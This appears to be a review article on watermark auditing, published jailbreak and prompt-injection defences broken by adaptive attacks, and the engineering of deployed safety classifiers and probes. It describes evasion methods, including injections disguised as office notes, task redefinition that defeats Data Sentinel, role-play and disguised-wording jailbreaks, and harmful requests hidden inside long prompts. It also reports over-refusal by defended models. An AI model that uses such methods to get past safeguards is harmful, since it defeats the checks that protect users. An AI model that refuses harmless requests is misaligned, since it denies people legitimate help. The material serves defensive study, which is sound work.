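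Whether a watermark identifies the user is harder to settle. The published version of SynthID-Text puts no information about the user into the text. But if a company gave every customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish this from a single shared key. That is probably slightly too strong, because a key can tilt word choice in a repeatable way, so two customers who sent the same prompt thousands of times could in principle compare their results to detect different keys. The test that Desyatirikov examined looks for such a tilt and found none in a Claude model. But customers could test only their own accounts, so they would still need an auditor to rule out special keys for other people.

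Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. A company could adopt two of them on its own: releasing matched outputs and detector scores, and disclosing its watermark settings, including whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text. Neither would cost much money or reveal the watermark key. The other three are independent audits, a shared test protocol and a common way to query every company's detector.

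They write that the Code specifies none of the missing institutions and procedures. That seems too harsh, because the Code sets the February deadline for interoperable detection and requires companies to measure errors across different kinds of content. But it does not provide an auditor or a common test.

### A useful signal, or compliance without proof?

There is a good case that the watermark is a useful signal. Anthropic and OpenAI describe most of its known weaknesses in their documents, and neither presents it as proof of authorship. Although rewriting would remove the mark, it can still identify long passages that people copy unchanged, which could help a fact-checker who has other evidence. If regulators had insisted on highly robust watermarks first, they might have got none for text. The restrictions on detectors are meant to be temporary, and the EU's AI Office will review the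 Code at least every two years.

Nemecek and colleagues fear that watermarking could instead become a "compliance ritual". A company can embed a mark, test it privately and withhold the detector, so outsiders will not learn how much of its text remains recognisable in use. The problem is worst for code, which the duty covers even though detection on open models was close to chance. Readers also cannot see the mark. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, a visible label is a separate step and largely the duty of whoever publishes the content.

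A company's compliance with the Code is reasonable evidence that its models usually mark their text, but weak evidence that anyone can find the mark later. OpenAI's watermark may satisfy the law even though its detector misses 83% of passages after a quarter of the words change, a figure that is public only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Outside researchers can now apply to use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors, so they could measure such losses themselves if the terms of access let them publish the results.

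## Why did published jailbreak defences fail against adaptive attackers?

Defences for language models have failed in much the same way as defences for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and broke all of them, fully or substantially. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also re-tested the image defences.

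Nasr and colleagues think that testing had become worse since then. By 2020, most papers on image models had attempted adaptive attacks, whereas papers on language models usually reused a fixed list of known attack prompts, or ran an existing attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. This is partly because gradient attacks are slow and unreliable on text. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing a pixel slightly, but can't change a word slightly in the same way. A defence can therefore survive a gradient attack merely because the attack is weak.

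### The attacks

Each automated attack repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close they come to achieving the attacker's goal, and uses the best ones to propose more. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the texts and its weights change in response to the scores. The team gave this model the method section of each defence's paper. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts each. The search version keeps a pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another grades from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The team used a gradient attack on only one defence.

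They also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents without knowing which defence, if any, was in place. Both the contestants and the search program attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

The team checked successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit its own scoring system. In one case, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

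### What the fixed tests had missed

Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as reading email or booking travel, and encounters planted instructions to do something else. AgentDojo supplies fixed attack templates, which many defence papers had used unchanged. The table compares one of these templates with the search attack for seven defences that an operator can add to any model. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

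| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
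| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any new defence tested on that model with that template would have received a perfect score. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

Some defences rely on instructions in the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rose from as low as 1% under the fixed attack to above 95% under the search attack. The 1% was for Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections, and which let through only 5% of attacks without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro,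 Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack.

Both methods assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But an attack can also succeed by presenting the malicious step as something the task requires, in which case emphasising the task doesn't help. The defences also barely slowed the attacker. The median successful search on Gemini took 14 queries with them and 13 without.

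A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an optimiser to find a protective prompt that blocks a collection of jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack did so in 96%. The prompt worked against the attacks used to optimise it, but new attacks of the usual kinds still got through.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of injected text so that it learns to ignore instructions that arrive as data. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. In the StruQ test, an attack succeeds if it makes the model output a chosen phrase instead of an answer, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case the team tried. Many of the attacks imitated messages from the system. As with images, training on attacks collected beforehand taught the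 models to resist little beyond those attacks.

The detectors were Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, which are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Many of the injections that evaded them read like routine office notes. The same sentence could be a real company policy or an attack, so a detector that lacks the context can't block it without also blocking real notes. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

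The attacker in these tests could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. Outsiders often can't, so the attack success rates against detectors partly reflect this extra access. But the contestants didn't have the confidence scores and still produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors.

Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. The original paper reported almost no missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to redefine the task instead of overriding it, and the attacker bypassed the check every time.

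MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, they probably came from planted text. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design looked for such injections and reached 95%. MELON's original test covered attacks that behave the same way in both runs, which an attacker has no reason to choose.

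### Circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker method is especially informative because its developers tested it more thoroughly than most and outsiders began to re-examine it almost immediately. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a defence shouldn't have to recognise attacks. People can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, but the model has to represent the harmful answer internally before it can write it. If training disrupts that representation, the wording of the request should not matter.

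The method starts with two copies of a model and trains one of them. Let r₀(x) be the representation of a text x inside the original copy, and r(x) the representation inside the copy in training. For harmful texts, training minimises

max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x))),

where cos is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For ordinary conversations and proper refusals, it minimises the distance

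‖r₀(x) − r(x)‖.

The total loss is a weighted sum of two parts. All the weight is on the harmful texts at the start of training, and the two parts have equal weight by the end. The trained model should therefore behave normally on ordinary requests but, if it begins a harmful answer, fail to continue it and produce nonsense or a refusal instead.

Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and wrote that it prevents harmful output "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests. A combined version called Cygnet reached 0.8%. Several of the attacks optimised their inputs against the defended model, which made this a much better test than a fixed list of inputs. The paper limited its conclusion to single-turn conversations, but the abstract did not mention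 this.

Some of the paper's methods and results suggested weaknesses in the defence. Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using static attacks. They also trained versions on single categories of harm and found that protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training data. This finding fits poorly with the idea that the defence does not depend on how a harmful answer comes about.

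One attack in the paper set the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, which gives the attacker far more freedom than any user has. It succeeded only 9.6% of the time on the defended Llama model. Researchers already knew from the image work that when such a powerful attack fails, the cause may be a flaw in the attack.

Confirm Labs, a research group, examined the released models within days in a post titled *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. The original gradient attacks had searched for inputs that make the model likely to begin its reply with a particular compliant phrase. Confirm Labs changed the phrase, and the fourth one it tried worked. It rated the model moderately vulnerable to this attack and highly vulnerable to another, guided by the model's internal activations. The second attack broke the model easily, even when the attack text had to read fluently.

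A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had chosen and tested the phrase on the same single example. The commenter wanted to know how much harder circuit breakers make an attack, and thought that a fourfold increase in the number of attempts would be a very strong result. Another reader replied that single cases count when the claim is about the worst case. They were arguing about different claims. One success is enough to refute robustness to powerful unseen attacks, but it gives almost no information about how much work the defence adds for an attacker. Another comment linked to a report that someone had jailbroken Cygnet within three hours.

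Confirm Labs also questioned whether the method preserved the model's usefulness, as the paper's abstract claimed. Zou and colleagues had found that Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on conversations with real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with the defence. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound suspicious, the defended model refused far more often than the other models tested. It refused to help someone with Covid get treatment because the request included the words "without breaking the law". Some of the extra protection may therefore have come from making the model more likely to refuse anything that sounded suspicious. Confirm Labs still considered the method a major step forward.

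In 2025, the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of the harmful requests they used. They group circuit breakers with defences trained on existing attacks. That isn't quite right, because the circuit-breaker training set consists mainly of harmful answers, and Zou and colleagues removed the requests for models that already refuse well. The defence probably failed because its training data covered only some of the ways a model can internally arrive at a harmful answer, and an attacker with enough attempts found others.

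The 100% success rate doesn't settle the question about effort, because the attacker had 160 attempts per request. If a model complied on only 2% of independent attempts, that many would still give the attacker a 96% chance of success. Zou and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply to either re-evaluation.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was also a closed model without safety training, which few criminals could obtain. But successful searches on Gemini needed a median of only 13 to 46 queries, so the extra computing power hardly mattered for those defences. It may matter more for newer models. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the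 defence. The team expects that more attempts would raise these figures, but did not test this.

The defences were mostly tested one at a time, whereas a company can combine several, including classifiers built for a specific product. The closest test to such a combination paired each external defence with the MetaSecAlign model. The strongest pairing, which used PIGuard, still failed in 64% of cases.

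The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences because each test followed the original paper's benchmark and definition of success, and making a model print a phrase is very different from making it send an email. The team also chose the defences for variety, so the results don't estimate how often defences fail in general. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Such a design would prevent most of the attacks in the team's scenarios, but it also limits which tasks the agent can do.

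A broken defence may still reduce the number of successful attacks. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.4% when MELON was added. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Participants chose how often to try each challenge, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the defence.

### How adaptive are newer tests?

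A test described as adaptive can still reveal little about how well a defence works. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking an ordinary language model to find and delete injected instructions before an agent reads the data. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, the combined success rate of four fixed AgentDojo attacks fell from 54.5% to zero, and the filter wrongly flagged only 0.56% of clean data. The adaptive test used a fuzzer, a program that varies attack templates and keeps the most successful ones. Templates developed against the defended agents succeeded 0.34% of the time, and the team concluded that PromptArmor "remains robust against strong adaptive attacks".

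But the fuzzer seems not to have adapted. PromptArmor missed 4.86% of the injections that the fuzzer had developed against undefended agents, but only 2.26% of those developed against PromptArmor. An attack adapted to a filter should evade it more often. The templates developed against PromptArmor were also weaker when there was no defence, succeeding in 37.0% of cases compared with 70.5% for the others. Almost every template probably failed against PromptArmor, which left the fuzzer with few successes to build on. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues avoids this problem by grading failed attempts, so that it can improve on near misses. They cite PromptArmor as an example of testing with an unadapted attack but didn't attack it themselves, so it might have held up against their search.

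Three papers from autumn 2026 make adaptive attacks central to their evaluations. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence of the same name against prompt injection, which alters a model's internal activations wherever the model reads a tool's output. *SteerProbe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks existing defences of a related kind for models that read both images and text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for web-browsing agents against deceptive pop-ups. The attackers in these tests differ greatly in what they know and how many attempts they can make.

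| Attack | What the attacker learns about the defence | What the attacker can change | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | The agent's responses and, for detectors, their scores | The wording, freely | Up to 800 per case |
| Wording search in *CounterSteer* | The agent's responses | A choice of 24 prepared wordings | 24 per case |
| AutoDojo in *CounterSteer* | Whether the attack on the live agent worked | The wording, freely | Six rounds |
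| Attack in *SteerProbe* | Whether the responses were harmful | A choice of 108 prepared variants | 500 for learning, then one per request |
| Web-agent benchmark | A description of the defence and its feedback | The pop-up's text and page background | Up to 10 per page |

CounterSteer (Russinovich) compares a model's activations when it follows an injected instruction and when it resists one. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, and the defence subtracts a fixed amount of it from every token of tool output, so there is no detector to evade. On five open models, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the agents kept 93–100% of their ordinary performance.

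The defence reduced the success rate of AutoDojo, a public attack program that rewrites injections against the live agent, from 67% to 17.5% on one of the two main models and from 73% to 18.8% on the other. But AutoDojo had only six rounds, and on the first model its unmodified starting texts accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 percentage points. A longer search might have found more successful attacks.

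In the wording search, CounterSteer often failed to stop attacks that keep the correct tool but change a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. These succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, while attacks that make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice succeeded in 3 of 18. The most effective wordings were bland corrections, but Russinovich had built the defence around text that claims authority. Most of the wordings came from the same set of variations used to build the defence, so even this search tested few unfamiliar ones.

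Other tests in the paper were less demanding than they sound. None of 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier public contest succeeded, but only 128 of them had worked on the undefended model. An attacker who knew the exact direction and strength of the steering succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. However, on the undefended model, the attacker's optimised text succeeded in 22 cases and a plain injection in 26, so the attack may have been poor. Russinovich states that the evaluation included no live human attackers and that two of the five models had no adaptive test. The paper is still much more useful to a developer than a single low success rate, because it identifies a class of attack that needs another safeguard.

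SteerProbe, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses from a fixed set of changes to text and images that keep the meaning of a request, such as rephrasing the question or sharpening the picture. It uses 500 queries to learn which changes work against a given defence, then submits one version of each new request. The share of harmful responses rose from 7.4% to 18.4% on average across 18 combinations of model, defence and benchmark, and it rose in every combination.

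Much of the increase in harmful responses came from random changes to the requests, without any adaptation by the attacker. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B defended by NullSteer gave harmful responses to 5.4% of the original requests, 19.6% of those with random changes and 27.6% of those with changes chosen by the attacking program. These figures are closer to a minimum than a worst case, because the attacker can't invent new changes and gets only one attempt per request.

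The experiment also shows that a fixed test can miss an improvement. When the team strengthened another defence, L2S, the rate stayed at 3.6% on the original requests but fell from 19.6% to 8.3% under SteerProbe. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 50.5% to 42.5%. A developer who measured the rate only on the original requests would have seen the loss of accuracy and no benefit.

Zhang and colleagues built 360 pages with pop-ups that look like routine sign-in or verification notices but have a button that leads to a harmful site or download. They tested web agents that see only screenshots and others that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. After up to ten rounds of adaptation, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs for both kinds of agent.

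That figure overstates the role of adaptation. The unadapted pages already succeeded in about 78% of runs against the screenshot agents and 81% against the others, averaged over the defences. Several of these defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the malicious purpose was visible on the page. Most of them failed here because the new pages hid that purpose. However, adaptation made a large difference for three defences, most clearly SnapGuard, which mainly judges how visually complex a screenshot is. Attack success against SnapGuard rose from 24% to 78% for the screenshot agents and from 16% to 81% for the others once the attacker could change the pages' appearance.

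The team then retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. Attack success fell to zero, but the detector flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agents and 77% for the others, up from 1% for both. The comparison appears to use the unadapted pages, and the paper reports no new attack on the retrained detector. The zero success rate therefore has the same weakness as results from the fixed tests the benchmark was meant to replace.

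## What did it take to deploy a jailbreak safeguard?

A detector that stops every attack but flags 39% of harmless pop-ups would be of little use in a browser. Anthropic had the same problem with Constitutional Classifiers, language models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Four months after publishing that result, Anthropic deployed a smaller version with a narrower scope in a product, and it has replaced or retrained the classifiers several times since. Google DeepMind has gone through a similar process for Gemini with a kind of detector that takes less compute to run.

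### From written rules to classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, the rules permit explaining household chemicals and restrict help with purifying controlled ones. A model without safety training then writes requests that cover each rule, with harmful and harmless answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless material from contractors. This produces a large labelled dataset for training the classifiers. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

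One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so the output classifier can't wait until an answer is finished. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Because the system can't reverse that decision, training gradually shifts from scoring the current estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far.

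### A prototype too strict to use

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. It offered them a reward of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and give it in their abstract as over 3,000. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

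None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, so their count of zero universal jailbreaks depends partly on the threshold they chose. They argue that many of the best-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had found that long, padded replies scored well with the automatic grader.

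One reported jailbreak did seem to succeed completely. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and its classifiers were expensive to run because Anthropic had built them from the same model they guarded. It therefore produced a diagnostic result, showing that classifiers could make universal jailbreaks very hard to find if the developer ignored the effect on ordinary users.

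The team revised the safeguard using a smaller model, many more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

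The revised version covered only chemical weapons, and its evidence came from automated tests. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Some attacks were meant to evade classifiers, but the team assembled them beforehand, so the attack set was static. When the team applied the revised method to the broader CBRN rules from the two-month test, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The thousands of hours of attacks therefore tested a different system from the one with the 0.38% figure.

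### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours spent. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included role-play and disguised wording.

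The 339 people counted in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had all got past the first question, so more had presumably tried. The four who finished needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader showed participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a weapon-maker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched them in a product. But a real attacker wouldn't have had to stop after a week.

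### Into a product

Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. They were part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), so they did not cover the subject of the public challenge.

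The deployed classifiers were also smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic warns in its safeguards report that this may make them less robust. It had some evidence to the contrary, as the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a saved set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. But these attacks came from tests of an early version, and people looking for weaknesses in the new classifiers could try others. A bounty programme and other testing before the launch found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it has remedies.

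Anthropic expected more jailbreaks, so it added ways to find and fix them. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A continuing bounty programme pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour if the work takes 50 hours.

To test how quickly it could patch the classifiers, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older and a newer half. It generated variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into the product could take days. The patch also raised the false positive rate on one set of difficult but legitimate biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

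Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a ten-week project, that would give an attacker access on as many as 7 to 14 days. The company considered this acceptable because it assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If someone could get enough help in a single day, occasional access would matter much more.

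### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of expert-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The team was worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

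Their solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front, which checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user.

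In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activity as input. The guarded model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

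Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by

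wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the averaged score and a higher score means more likely to be harmful. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can then treat the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless answer carries a large one.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores, with the probe's score weighted at 55%. In the next table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

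| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and clear. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are so small and because the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

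No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final version.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was measured on an older system with different rules and thresholds, and on different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

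The announcement also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries during a month of "deployment". The paper describes a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on the scores, and the 0.05% is the share of all queries that it flagged. Some of the flagged queries could have been real attacks. A shadow deployment provides much better evidence about false alarms than a benchmark does, because the queries come from real users. It provides less evidence about robustness, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a safeguard that doesn't block them.

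### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes worked fairly well on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test long prompts, the team placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of software code. One standard kind of probe missed 88% of these prompts, and another missed 99%.

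The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and harmless ones score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which suggests an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 100 harmful tokens barely change the average from −1. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

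Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. As a compromise, the team takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage can then stand out, while one odd token has less influence.

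| Detector | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe using highest scores | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
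| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The defence in the third row would look excellent without the last column. Its false-positive rate happens to be about the same as the share of traffic that Anthropic's prototype refused. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten attacks adaptive, but they are closer to a static attack set, because another model rewrote each attack only once, as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

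To set the thresholds, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and refusals annoy many people. A false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question counted only a twenty-fifth as much as one on ordinary traffic. This may suit Google's users as a whole, but it exposes security professionals to more false alarms. The team set the thresholds on different data from the final test, which avoids one common oracle condition, but chose which probe to feature after comparing test results.

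They also let the probe pass uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either detector alone. A combination that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt also had a lower error rate than Flash, but these error rates were very uncertain.

Google has since deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. However, the error rates they report come from test sets, and the deployed probes may differ from the one they selected.

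### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic went back to accepting many false alarms for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. When it released the model on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. It later said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

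Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes the correction. The company rewrote the constitution to describe in detail a wider range of permitted harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology queries were switched to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or a symptom. Anthropic still blocked queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

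The 85% figure measures convenience and doesn't show how secure the new classifier is. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no catch rate before or after the change. Blocking nearly everything had provided a wide safety margin, and Anthropic deliberately gave up part of it in the update. Whether that made jailbreaks easier depends on how well the new classifier distinguishes, in the remaining cases, requests it should block from those it should allow.

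### What changed between experiment and product

The main changes are similar for both companies, though Anthropic has published more about them. The table shows how Anthropic's classifiers changed from the early tests to the later systems.

| What changed | Early tests | Later systems | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Mostly attacks on eight or ten questions | Mostly harmless requests on many subjects | Little, because Anthropic holds the traffic data |
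| False-positive budget | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.05% flagged in the 2026 shadow deployment | Whether their own harmless questions get through |
| Delay and cost | Large classifiers | A probe on everything and a larger classifier on 5.5% | Response times, but not computing costs |
| Scope | CBRN weapons, then chemical weapons | Biological weapons at first | Roughly which subjects the system blocks |
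| Monitoring and patching | Fixed classifiers in the public challenge | Later review, bounties and retraining | Whether a known jailbreak still works |

False positives probably limited deployment most. The prototype would have refused about 440,000 of every million conversations, compared with 500 at the rate in the 2026 trial. Anthropic achieved this reduction partly with better classifiers and partly by narrowing the rules and changing the thresholds. Only the better classifiers are purely an improvement in the technique, and the published figures don't separate the effects of the three changes.

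Anyone with an account can check some of Fable's false alarms, because users can normally see when the system switches to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, the classifiers run on every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the system blocks some requests without offering another model. A group of doctors could send the same 500 harmless questions before and after an update and count the switches. They could not reproduce the 85% figure, because it depends on what all users ask.

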